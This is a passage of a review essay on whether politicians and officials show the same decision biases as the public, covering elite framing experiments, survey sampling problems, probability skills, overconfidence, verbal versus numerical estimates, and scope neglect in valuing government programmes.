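Kertzer's studies had low power, so they could have missed real gaps between officials and citizens. If they had, on average, a 50% chance of detecting a real gap, then finding that 24% of gaps were significant before correction would imply real gaps for about 42% of treatments. The studies would detect half of these, or 21% of all treatments, and 5% of the remaining 58%, or about 3% of all treatments, would show significant gaps by chance. Some of the real gaps might be too small to matter, but the 88% figure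 can't be read as the share of treatments to which officials and citizens respond equally.

### Why selecting the treatments that worked exaggerates the gap

Looking only at treatments that had a significant effect is one response to these problems, but it introduces a bias of its own. The shares with gaps are then much higher, at 43% for treatments that significantly affected the public and 63% for those that significantly affected elites.

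Suppose a wording shifts both officials and citizens by 10 points, so there is no gap, and each of many teams tests it on 150 officials and 1,500 citizens. The estimated effect on officials has to reach 16 points to be significant, so every team that finds a significant effect on officials has overestimated it. These teams' estimates would average about 21 points for officials but still about 10 for citizens, an apparent gap of 11 points. About 11% of these teams would find a statistically significant gap, instead of the usual 5%.

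Selecting treatments that had a significant effect on the public creates the opposite error, making officials look less responsive than they are. This error is usually smaller because samples of the public are usually larger, so the 43% figure is probably a better guide than the 63% figure. But it is still imprecise, because with 12 gaps among 28 treatments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 61%, even assuming the treatments are independent.

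Selection can't explain all the gaps, because it changes which treatments a researcher counts but doesn't create new gaps. If there were no real gaps among the 90 combined effects, four or five would be significant by chance before correction, but Guntermann and Lenz found 32.

Researchers could avoid this bias by choosing treatments that other evidence has shown to work, such as the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman had shown decades earlier that its wording has a large effect. The similar effects that Sheffer and colleagues found among MPs and citizens are therefore much better evidence that the two groups respond alike than a pair of null results would be.

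### Which officials answer surveys?

Officials are hard to recruit. POLPOP II, a survey of national and regional politicians in thirteen countries in 2022 and 2023, reached 1,188 politicians, or 30% of those the researchers sought. Response rates ranged from 12% in Canada to 85% in Flanders, and persuading a politician to participate took about three attempts on average. Even if all 1,188 had taken part in the same two-version experiment, a comparison with 1,500 citizens could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

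Online surveys often get lower response rates. In *Invitation letters increase response rates in elite surveys*, Giger and Pereira (2025) randomly chose some local politicians to receive a posted invitation as well as an email. The letters raised the response rate by 4.6 percentage points in Germany, at a cost of about €16 per completed survey, and by 2.1 points in the United Kingdom, at about €37. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021), a blog post by researchers who had run such studies, reports that elites were more willing to participate when they were assured of anonymity and ethics approval, and when they understood what they would gain.

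A low response rate doesn't bias the comparison between two wordings, because participants are still assigned a version at random. But the results may not apply to politicians in general if those who decline would have responded differently to the wording. Participants in POLPOP II were close to their parliaments' average age, but in all fourteen samples (the researchers surveyed Belgium's two language communities separately) they had served for less time on average than the politicians they were meant to represent. In Germany, for instance, participants had served an average of 6.2 years, compared with 8.6 years for the politicians they were meant to represent.

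If experience makes politicians less sensitive to framing, surveys like this one will underestimate how much officials differ from the public. The sample may also be politically unbalanced. Right-wing parties held 44% of the seats in the Dutch parliament, but their members made up 29% of the 38 Dutch participants.

If staff answer surveys for politicians, politicians could look more like the public than they are. The POLPOP II researchers prevented this by attending every survey, either in person or remotely. If staff had hidden gaps in other studies, in-person experiments should show more gaps than the rest. Guntermann and Lenz found slightly fewer. Before correction, gaps were significant in 14 of 52 in-person cases (27%), compared with 36% overall. Staff answers are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the similarity that Kertzer found.

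Politicians might also behave differently because they know researchers are studying them. Naurin and Öhberg, in *Ethics in Elite Experiments*, asked 1,864 Swedish politicians and 3,755 citizens how ethically problematic they found various research practices, on a scale from 1 (very problematic) to 7 (completely unproblematic). Politicians rated survey experiments 4.4 on average and citizens 4.9, so neither group objected much, but politicians were a little more wary. Both groups were more bothered by researchers who failed to analyse the data or report the results. Younger politicians and those with a university education were more accepting of experiments, so willingness to participate may depend on traits that also affect how people respond to framing.

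Naurin and Öhberg point out that Swedish politicians have few staff and generally trust researchers. They suspect that politicians in countries with less trust in social science, such as the United States, would be more concerned.

Most of these experiments also ask about hypothetical decisions that have no consequences for the participant. An MP who chooses the risky option when 600 imaginary lives are at stake doesn't have to face the families or explain the choice to voters. Citizens don't either, but MPs normally face such consequences in their work, so removing them may change MPs' answers more. The measured gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap in real decisions.

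### Experiments on entrenching party power

Recent paired experiments show how much the gap can depend on what researchers ask. In *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) first asked American local politicians and citizens abstract questions about majority rule, such as whether a majority has a duty to respect minority rights. Politicians expressed more support for minority rights than citizens did. Bram then ran five experiments, three with politicians and two with the public, to test whether these principles held when a participant's own party stood to benefit.

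In the first three experiments, participants considered proposals that would weaken the minority party, such as letting a governor appoint everyone who draws the voting districts. Some read that their own party was in control and would benefit, while others did not learn which party was in control. Bram measured support on a scale that can be read as 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support).

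| Group | Participants surveyed | Increase in support when own party benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Local politicians | 486 | 17 points |
| State legislators | 308 | 12 points |
| Public | 1,012 | 11 points |

The treatment clearly moved all three groups, so these results avoid the problem of two null effects. State legislators responded almost exactly as the public did. Local politicians responded somewhat more, with a 6-point gap that is more than twice its standard error, by a rough calculation from the standard errors Bram reports. The comparison isn't exact because citizens considered four proposals and local politicians only two of them.

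Only 3.7% of the invited local officials completed the first survey, and 5.4% of the invited state legislators responded to theirs. About a fifth of the legislators who responded were from New Hampshire, which has an unusually large legislature.

Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*, surveyed 534 state legislators and found that they supported undemocratic practices less than the public did. This difference in overall support is consistent with Bram's results. When Bram's participants did not know which party would benefit, average support was 34 among state legislators and 44 among the public. Learning that their own party would benefit raised support by about as much among legislators as among the public.

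In the last two experiments, 502 local politicians and 1,004 citizens chose between pairs of imaginary political outcomes. Each outcome specified who had won the 2024 elections, how election law had changed and how the participant's pay had changed. Local politicians were 57 percentage points more likely to choose an outcome if their party won the presidency and Congress than if it lost both. For citizens, the difference was 34 points.

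Bram emphasises that both groups cared more about winning than about a law banning all the other party's candidates. But winning affected local politicians' choices by 23 points more than citizens', which is a large gap. Some of it may come from the pay changes, which local politicians largely ignored, perhaps because many of them earn little from office. Citizens gave pay more weight, so in a forced choice the election result decided fewer of their answers.

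## Do officials handle probabilities better than the public?

British MPs answer simple probability questions correctly about twice as often as the public, and Dutch MPs seem less inclined than students to exaggerate small probabilities. But officials are roughly as overconfident as other people about what they know. Overconfidence probably affects more decisions than poor arithmetic, because ministers often have to decide how far to trust an uncertain judgement and seldom have to multiply probabilities.

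Calculating probabilities, weighing them in decisions, and judging how sure to be are separate skills. Someone can work out the chance of two heads in a row and still pay far too much to eliminate a 1% risk, or feel 90% sure of claims that are true little more than half the time.

### Calculating a probability

In late 2011, interviewers from the polling company Ipsos MORI asked 97 British MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two spins of a coin. Each spin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so the answer is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Only 40% of the MPs got it right. The Royal Statistical Society, a professional body for statisticians, commissioned a second survey ten years later, in which 52% of 101 MPs answered correctly. According to the society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*, the share who wrongly answered 50% fell from 45% to 32%.

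In *Behind the numbers*, the statistician Anthony Masters considers a real improvement likely, but his 95% interval for the change runs from −1 to 24 percentage points. The surveys also differed in ways that could have helped the later group. The second survey specified a "fair" coin, and MPs answered it online, where they could look up the answer or ask someone.

The party results are another reason for caution. Based on the failure rates in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?*, 53% of Conservative MPs and 23% of Labour MPs were right in 2011. Ten years later, 50% of Conservatives and 53% of Labour MPs were right. Nearly all the improvement was among Labour MPs, and with so few MPs from each party, it may reflect which ones happened to take part.

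The Royal Statistical Society put the same questions to 2,001 British adults in December 2021 and reported the results in *Heads or tails?* (2022).

| Question | MPs correct | Public correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of two heads | 52% | 25% |
| Mean of five dice rolls | 64% | 25% |
| Most common of the five rolls | 63% | 23% |
| Probability of infection after a positive test | 16% | 15% |

MPs did much better on the first three questions, by margins far too large to be due to chance. Education may explain much of the difference, since most MPs are graduates and the Society compared them with adults in general.

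The last question is the closest to a real briefing. Respondents were told that one in 1,000 people without a virus will test positive, and were asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have it. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information, because the likelihood depends on how common the virus is. Suppose the test detects every infection. In a town of 100,000 people where 100 have the virus, about 100 healthy people will also test positive, so someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the virus. If 5,000 people have the virus, 95 healthy people will test positive, and the chance is 98%.

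MPs did no better than the public on this question, although they had lived through almost two years of COVID-19 testing and legislation by the time they answered. There were six options, including "don't know", so a random choice would have been correct about 17% of the time. MPs' advantage on questions about coins and dice did not extend to the reasoning needed to interpret a screening programme or an alarm system.

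Experience in parliament may help with the easier questions. Of the MPs first elected between 2001 and 2009, 68% got the coin question right, compared with 38% of those elected in 2019. But both groups were small, and the longer-serving MPs had won several elections, so they may have differed from the newcomers from the start.

MPs also seem less willing than the public to admit that they don't know an answer. Almost two-thirds of the public said they didn't know when asked about the dice, and one of the Society's vice-presidents remarked that the public was more comfortable admitting this than MPs were. In the 2011 survey, about three-quarters of MPs felt confident with numbers, although most could not give the probability of two heads.

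### Giving a probability the right weight

Even people who understand a probability perfectly may not give it the right weight in a decision. In prospect theory, this weight is the *w* in the formula for a gamble's value. Tversky and Kahneman published a way of calculating it in 1992. With their estimate for a typical person choosing between gains, it is

*w(p)* = *p*^0.61 / (*p*^0.61 + (1 − *p*)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

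which gives the following weights.

| Actual probability | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 95% | 79% |
| 99% | 91% |

People treat a 1% chance as if it were more than 5%, and a 99% chance as if it were far from certain. In *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, Vieider and Vis (2019) call the extra weight people give to changes near 0% the possibility effect, and the extra weight they give to changes near 100% the certainty effect.

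These weights could affect how a budget is divided. Suppose three medical research programmes would each save 1,000 lives if they succeeded, and extra funding would raise the first programme's chance of success from 0 to 1%, the second's from 40% to 41% and the third's from 99% to 100%. Each increase would save ten lives on average. But the weights rise by 5.5, 0.5 and 8.8 percentage points, so a person with these weights would value the first increase about 11 times as much as the second, and the third more than 15 times as much as the second.

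Dutch MPs appear less prone than students to the mistake of overweighting very small probabilities and underweighting very large ones. Vis and Stolwijk report that Vieider and Vis found this in the experiment Linde and Vis ran with members of parliament. If so, an MP would find it easier than a student to see that the three programmes offer equal value.

*How politicians make decisions under risk* describes a test of a related inconsistency, the common ratio effect. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair has the same prizes as the first, with both probabilities divided by four, so under expected utility theory a person should choose the same way in both. This was one of the tests behind the finding that elected politicians broke such rules less than students did.

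Both comparisons use students, so it is still unknown whether politicians weigh probabilities better than voters do. If they do, the two groups could come into conflict, because voters would want to spend more on eliminating a remote danger than their representatives thought sensible.

### Judging how likely a scenario is

Officials often have to estimate probabilities themselves, and a vivid scenario can mislead them. People commit the conjunction error when they judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman found that people gave a higher probability to a flood caused by an earthquake in California than to a flood somewhere in North America, even though every flood of the first kind is also one of the second.

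Vis and Stolwijk tested their Dutch local politicians and students for this error with three scenarios. In the first, participants read a description of a woman called Vera that fitted the stereotype of a feminist, then ranked three statements by likelihood: that she was a bank employee, that she was active in the feminist movement, and that she was both. The third statement can't be more likely than either of the others, yet 134 of the 186 politicians who answered (72%) ranked it above at least one of them. Students made the error slightly more often, but the difference was only marginally significant.

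The 72% is less damning than it looks, because politicians who ranked the three statements at random would have made the error 67% of the time (four of the six possible orders contain it). The result was stronger in the original American version of the task, where 85% of people judged the woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The Dutch politicians' rankings imply that exactly half of them made the equivalent judgement, the same share as expected by chance. The stereotype did have some influence, because 30% of them chose the order that fitted it best, about twice the share expected from random ranking.

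In the second scenario, one group estimated the chance that their municipality would make the front pages of all major newspapers in the next year. Another group estimated the chance that it would do so because of a terrorist attack on King's Day, a national holiday. Both politicians and students thought front-page coverage for any reason was more likely, so neither made the error here.

The third scenario did produce it. Politicians gave a higher probability to an earthquake in Groningen, a northern province, than to a natural disaster anywhere in the eastern half of the Netherlands, which includes Groningen. The difference was only just significant. Students gave higher probabilities to both events, but the gap between the two was similar. This ranking may not be a mistake, because gas extraction causes Groningen's earthquakes and most of them are small. A well-informed councillor might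 expect one every year without considering it natural or a disaster.

Two further tasks tested scope neglect, the failure to account for a problem's size. Some participants read about 23 people causing a nuisance in the municipality, and others about 53. Politicians rated the two problems as almost equally important, at 4.9 and 4.8 on a six-point scale, and set aside similar budgets for them. Students rated the larger problem as slightly more important and gave it more money.

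Politicians did worse than students only in this part of the study, and the evidence for a real gap is weak. Vis and Stolwijk describe the difference in the importance ratings as significant, but an earlier analysis of the same data found no significant difference. The politicians were also thinking about their own municipality, while the students were thinking about Apeldoorn, where few of them lived. A flat budget can also make sense if the council has to employ at least one person to deal with the problem, however many troublemakers there are.

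Although politicians' budgets were flat, both they and the public said, when asked directly, that spending should depend on the number of people causing trouble. Each participant had seen only one number and so had nothing to compare it with. Asking first for a budget per troublemaker did not make either group's total budgets more sensitive to the number.

Vis and Stolwijk found no sign that long-serving politicians, or party spokespersons on safety and public order, did better than their colleagues. They advise caution about the result for long service because many politicians did not say how long they had been in office. Self-rated skill at mathematics made no clear difference either.

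### How sure officials are of their own judgements

The largest body of evidence on officials and probability concerns overconfidence. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, so the study largely avoids the low response rates common in surveys of politicians.

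Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman then checked their calibration, or how well their estimates matched the facts. Only 57% of the statements to which officials gave a 90% chance were true, compared with the 90% expected from a well-calibrated person. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

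Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), averaged over all of a person's answers. Lower scores are better. An official who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If 57% of the statements the official rates at 90% are true, the average score for them is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.35. Saying 57% each time would average about 0.25.

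Someone who gives every statement a 50% chance of being true always scores 0.25, and lower scores are better. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. They had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge, and 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

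Friedman compares the officials with two groups of non-officials. The first was recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The second volunteered for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament.

| Stated probability | True, officials | True, Mechanical Turk | True, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

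The forecasting volunteers look far better calibrated, but they could do research first and answered different questions, and calibration depends on how hard the questions are. The Mechanical Turk comparison is fairer because those 775 people took the same survey as one of the American classes, although the table's figures for officials cover all the classes. This comparison suggests that officials are about as overconfident as the public at 80%, and perhaps slightly less overconfident at 95%.

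Officials' answers also depended on which outcome a question mentioned. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Since the two can't both be true, the average answers should have added up to no more than 100%. Across 280 questions in such pairs, they added up to 110%.

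Officials' probability estimates showed an equivalence framing effect. Their estimates for an event and its opposite added up to about 110%, so the chance they gave the same event differed by about 10 percentage points depending on which of the two the question named. Engineers asked for the chance that a dam will fail may thus give a higher figure than the one implied by their estimate of the chance that it will hold. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with what a survey puts to them. The estimates came only from officials, so they don't show whether the public is more or less susceptible.

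A warning that took an average of two minutes to read reduced the officials' overconfidence. Before the survey, Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen participants how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not see the warning. Even the warned group scored worse than someone who answered 50% every time would have. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

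The officials in Friedman's surveys gave quick answers with nothing at stake, and official procedures may correct some of the bias. Friedman cites an analysis showing that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts they made in their work. A minister answering a question in a meeting, without the time, colleagues and reviewers those analysts had, is probably closer to the officials in the surveys.

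### Should advisers use words or numbers?

American intelligence agencies have traditionally described probabilities in words such as "likely" and "remote". Advocates of using numbers argue that different readers interpret the same word differently. Friedman (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff used the word "fair" in assessing the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In 1977, one of the generals involved was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures, and he thought the misreading of that word had been one of the main misunderstandings in the episode.

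Opponents of numerical probabilities worry that a figure such as 65% can look like the result of a calculation when it is only someone's opinion. A leading textbook on intelligence warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". If so, officials who receive numbers might approve risky plans too readily, give analysts' opinions too much weight, or stop looking for further evidence too soon.

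In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested these predictions on officials and the public. They wrote three imaginary proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and support for local forces fighting an insurgency. Participants read the odds either in words or as percentages, then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the proposal and their support for waiting for more information. The main sample of officials had 208 people, and the public sample had 1,458. Another 199 officials read only a version of the hostage rescue with middling odds.

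That version allows the best comparison, because all three samples read it.

| Sample | Change in support when the odds were in numbers |
|---|---|
| Officials, main sample | −0.92 |
| Officials, second sample | −0.81 |
| Public | −0.98 |

Numbers made all three groups more cautious by nearly the same amount. In the second sample of officials, support for waiting also rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The three predictions failed among both officials and the public.

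The results for the other proposals are weaker. When numbers replaced words, average support across all the proposals fell by 0.45 points among the public but by only 0.10 in the main sample of officials, a drop that was not statistically significant. Officials may react less than the public to the switch, or the switch may have mattered most for the hostage rescue proposal.

Numbers may have prompted caution because they let readers combine probabilities. In the middling version, it was "likely" that the hostages were at the suspected site and "very likely" that soldiers could save them if they were there. The numerical version replaced these terms with 65% and 80%. Multiplying them gives a 52% chance of success, which sounds much less promising than "likely" and "very likely".

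Another possible reason is that readers did not take the words and the numbers to mean the same thing. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into seven equal parts, one for each term, and converted each term to roughly the middle of its part, so "unlikely" became 35%. But an earlier review that they cite found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Many readers who were told that the raid was "unlikely" to harm civilians may have imagined a much smaller risk than the one stated in the numerical version. Some of the extra caution could therefore be a response to worse odds rather than to the use of numbers.

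### When officials produce the numbers themselves

Both officials and members of the public were somewhat less accurate when they expressed their own estimates in numbers instead of words. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials and another 1,561 members of the public to estimate the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Some used percentages and others chose from the seven verbal terms. Using percentages made the average Brier score 14% worse among officials and 11% worse among the public.

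Using numbers instead of words led both officials and the public to give more extreme answers, on average 7 percentage points further from 50%. Officials' answers were an average of 26 points away from 50% when they used numbers (equivalent to 76% or 24%) and 19 points away when they used words. The public's answers were 29 and 22 points away. Officials were slightly less extreme in both formats and more accurate overall.

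How much accuracy people lose by using words instead of numbers depends on what the words are taken to mean. When the researchers scored each term according to how people normally use it, the loss shrank to 6% among officials and 4% among the public. Most of this loss came from the less accurate participants. Those who scored better than the median showed no significant difference between words and numbers, so Friedman and colleagues expect that trained analysts would lose less accuracy. They conclude that the results favour numbers on balance, but do not claim that numbers have no drawbacks.

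Later evidence suggests that using words doesn't prevent overconfidence either. In Friedman's larger study, some officials answered in words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. Numbers make such errors easy to measure, so an agency can show its analysts how accurate their estimates were and help them improve.

An adviser can also reduce the risk of false precision by stating separately how good the evidence is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgement is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and that figure rests on excellent evidence. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a foreign leader's plans might also say 50%, but new information could change that estimate completely. A briefing that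 says only "50%" or "even chance" hides this difference.

Agencies that prefer to express probabilities in words could choose those words better. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) drew up lists of probability terms based on evidence of how people interpret each term. In two tests, readers understood these lists better than those then used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

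Researchers have mostly studied the writing and reading of estimates separately. The officials who became more cautious in the hostage scenario were reading odds that the researchers had made up. In a ministry, an overconfident analyst might write "95%" instead of "very likely", and the minister would then take the figure at face value. A useful experiment would give real analysts' estimates to real decision-makers, both as numbers and as words, and count how often each format led to a good decision.

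## Do officials respond to how many people a harm affects?

Officials respond to the size of a harm or benefit, but much less than proportionally. *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact* (Toma and Bell, 2024), the largest comparison so far, asked US federal employees and members of the public what various government programmes were worth. When a programme did ten times as much good, the federal employees valued it about 2.1 times as highly and the public about 1.6 times as highly. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

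This scope neglect is especially harmful when a danger is improbable but very large, because its size is the main reason to worry about it. A 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people causes 100 deaths on average, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 10 million causes 1,000.

If felt loss grows with the square root of the number of deaths, as in the earlier examples, then the felt loss weighted by probability is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2, for the likelier accident and 0.0001 × √10,000,000, or about 0.32, for the rarer one. An official who felt this way would give the rarer accident a tenth of the priority of the likelier one, although based on expected deaths it deserves ten times the priority.

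People who overweight small probabilities would move the rarer accident back up the list. Dutch MPs seem less prone to overweighting than students, so scope neglect may distort the MPs' priorities more.

### How people value large numbers of lives

*Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) describes several ways of valuing lives with the formula *R = X × N^b*, where *R* is the size of the response, *X* is the response to one victim and *N* is the number of victims. If *b* is 1, every life counts equally. If *b* is between 0 and 1, each additional life adds less to the response than the one before. In the most extreme version, *b* is negative and the response shrinks as the number of victims grows.

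Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people value saving the same number of lives less when more lives are at risk. In one study, participants thought saving 4,500 refugees was more beneficial in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. They seem to have reacted to the share saved (41% versus 2%) as well as the number.

People don't necessarily endorse this way of choosing. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 people at the University of Vienna how a charity should divide its money, and most preferred a rule that gave every person in need the same amount. Most of them then preferred a project that would save 102 of 115 starving people to one that would save 105 of 247. Their choice would save only three fewer people, but it went against the rule they had just chosen.

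Disaster aid shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Dickert and colleagues note that the 2010 earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and drew more than $3 billion in aid, while that year's floods in Pakistan affected about 20 million and drew $2.2 billion. That is at least $1,000 per affected person in Haiti and $110 in Pakistan. *Natural disasters and foreign aid allocation* reports that foreign aid does not go to the poorest and most affected countries after natural disasters.

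Scope neglect is only one possible reason. Donors may have strategic interests in some countries, and a dollar may do more good in one disaster than in another. An experiment can rule out these other explanations by changing only the size of the benefit.

### Toma and Bell's experiment

Toma and Bell recruited 191 federal employees from 22 agencies in 2021. All of them produced, interpreted or acted on evidence about government programmes, and their most common rank was the second-highest of the 15 grades on the main federal pay scale. Toma and Bell later ran a similar survey of 500 members of the public. These details come from their 2022 working paper, which has the same title as the published article. The working paper's main figures match those in the article's abstract.

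Each federal employee read six short descriptions of imaginary programmes, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers randomly varied three features:

- how many people the programme reached
- whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only an earlier step towards it
- how long its effects lasted

They combined these features into a single measure of impact, person-years of benefit. Suppose an advertisement for a health group reaches 1 million people, 10% of them click on it, and 1% of those who click join the group for a year. The impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1, or 1,000 person-years.

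Every programme had four versions, and the best had 10, 100 and 1,000 times the impact of the other three. After reading one version, participants chose the highest cost at which they would still fund the programme from their department's budget. The options ran from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

The researchers then estimated the elasticity of these valuations, which is the percentage change in value for each 1% change in impact. Value rises in proportion to impact when the elasticity is 1 and doesn't change when it is 0. With a constant elasticity *e*, multiplying the impact by *k* multiplies the value by *k^e*. The elasticity was 0.33 among policymakers (Toma and Bell's term for the federal employees) and 0.21 among the public, which gives the following results.

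| Increase in impact | Proportional increase in value | Policymakers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 4.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 9.8 times | 4.3 times |

Toma and Bell describe an elasticity of 0.33 as a 33% rise in value when impact doubles. That approximation is accurate only for small changes. For a doubling, the formula gives a rise of about 26%.

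The table stops at 1,000 because the researchers tested nothing larger. The same formula would imply that policymakers value helping a billion people about 95 times as much as helping a thousand, but there is no evidence for this. Their valuations might level off long before a billion, or jump once a programme covered the whole country.

### Are policymakers more sensitive than the public?

In the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, the economist Markus Goldstein writes that the public appears "markedly less sensitive" to impact than policymakers, but the data don't establish this. The gap of 0.12 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.29, so policymakers could be more than twice as sensitive as the public or slightly less sensitive.

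Bell and Toma planned to recruit 500 policymakers but found this harder than expected and ended up with fewer (*Understanding and Improving Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, the study's public registration, 2021). With 500, a gap of 0.12 would have been right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The separate elasticities for each feature are more revealing.

| Feature | Policymakers | Public |
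|---|---|---|
| Number of people reached | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Type of outcome | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Duration of effects | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Policymakers were no more sensitive than the public to the number of people affected, and may have been less so. When ten times as many people were affected, policymakers valued a programme about 1.7 times as highly and the public about 2.1 times as highly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the finding that Dutch local politicians set aside similar budgets whether there were 23 or 53 troublemakers.

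Duration accounts for most of the policymakers' apparent advantage, with a gap of 0.32, more than twice its standard error. Because there are three features to compare, this result is weaker evidence than it would be if duration were the only one. Toma and Bell suggest that duration is easier to grasp because it comes in familiar units such as days and years, and that effects lasting only a few days may have stood out.

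These policymakers were probably more sensitive than officials in general. Colleagues who led their agencies' work on evidence had picked many of them, and the researchers told many that they had been chosen for their experience with evidence. Only 13% of those invited completed the survey. The descriptions also listed little except the three features, whereas a real proposal might mention the number of people once in forty pages. However, officials normally have weeks or months to consider a real programme and can consult colleagues.

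Policymakers who judged the value of programmes in their own field were more sensitive to impact than those who judged unfamiliar ones, which suggests that knowing the subject helps. Seniority and general experience with evaluations had no clear effect. But the researchers didn't assign people to familiar or unfamiliar subjects at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Members of the public who did better on a four-question numeracy test, which the policymakers didn't take, were considerably more sensitive to impact. Numeracy may therefore help people notice how large a benefit is, although other research has linked higher numeracy to larger framing effects.

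### Two ways to make size easier to judge

Toma and Bell also tested two decision aids. The first showed two versions of the same programme side by side, one of which was always the version with the greatest impact. The second was a calculator that showed the annual cost per person helped next to each possible total cost. For a programme with an impact of 1,000 person-years, for example, it would show $3,000 next to a total of $3 million. The calculator used only figures that participants could already see.

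| Presentation | Policymakers' elasticity | Public's elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Side by side | 0.59 (+0.26) | 0.46 (+0.25) |
| Calculator | 0.53 (+0.20) | 0.38 (+0.17) |
| Both together | Not tested | 0.60 (+0.39) |

Each aid increased sensitivity in both groups by more than chance would explain. When policymakers saw the programmes side by side, they valued a programme with ten times the impact 3.9 times as highly, up from 2.1 times. Members of the public who had both aids were more sensitive than policymakers who had neither, so how the information was presented mattered more than whether the reader worked in government.

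The aids worked mainly by lowering the value people gave to the least effective programmes, and barely changed the value they gave to the most effective ones. If warnings about danger work the same way, putting a major threat beside a minor one might persuade an official to spend less on the minor threat without spending more on the major one.

Among the public, the side-by-side display clearly increased sensitivity to the number of people affected, but the calculator didn't. The calculator helped more with the type of outcome, which takes more arithmetic to judge. An adviser who mainly wants readers to notice how many people are affected should therefore probably use a side-by-side display.

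Participants who had already used either aid were no more sensitive to impact when they next valued a programme without one. *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, a summary from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the US government unit that ran the survey, therefore recommends building such comparisons into the documents that officials read. It also suggests that officials decide on several programmes on the same day. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment compared two versions of one programme, and it is harder to compare different kinds of programme, such as a vaccination campaign and a flood barrier.

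### Could low elasticity reflect preferences or budgets?

An official could fully understand a programme's impact and still not value the programme in proportion to it. Launching a programme may bring political credit regardless of how many people it helps. Budgets also limit what officials can offer. The typical valuation among policymakers was $3 million, and a department with $20 million to spend couldn't offer $30 million for a programme that does ten times as much good.

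Toma and Bell reply that the aids would then have made little difference. The calculator gave people no new facts and no larger budget, yet it changed what they were willing to pay. Toma and Bell conclude that part of the problem is that it's hard to turn several figures into one judgement of value. Policymakers who felt more certain of their answers were also more sensitive to impact, which supports this explanation.

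In a further survey, Toma and Bell asked 250 other members of the public how much valuations should change when impact rises tenfold. The most common answer was tenfold. Participants typically predicted that both policymakers and the public would come close to this, increasing their valuations ninefold. Most people thus seem to think that valuations should be proportional to impact, and don't seem to realise how far their own fall short.

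This is good evidence that preferences and budgets can't explain everything, but they may still explain a lot. Even with both aids, the public's elasticity was only 0.60, well short of 1. Participants may also have guessed the expected answer from the side-by-side display, which showed the same programme twice with one figure changed. Toma and Bell consider this bias unlikely because participants didn't know which screens were meant to help them.

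### Effect size in a larger survey of officials

More recent evidence suggests that officials do respond strongly to impact when they compare programmes. In a November 2025 survey for *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local officials pairs of imaginary programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. Nearly all the officials were employees rather than elected politicians. They read about 15 features of each programme, including its cost, its political support and the quality of the evidence for it.

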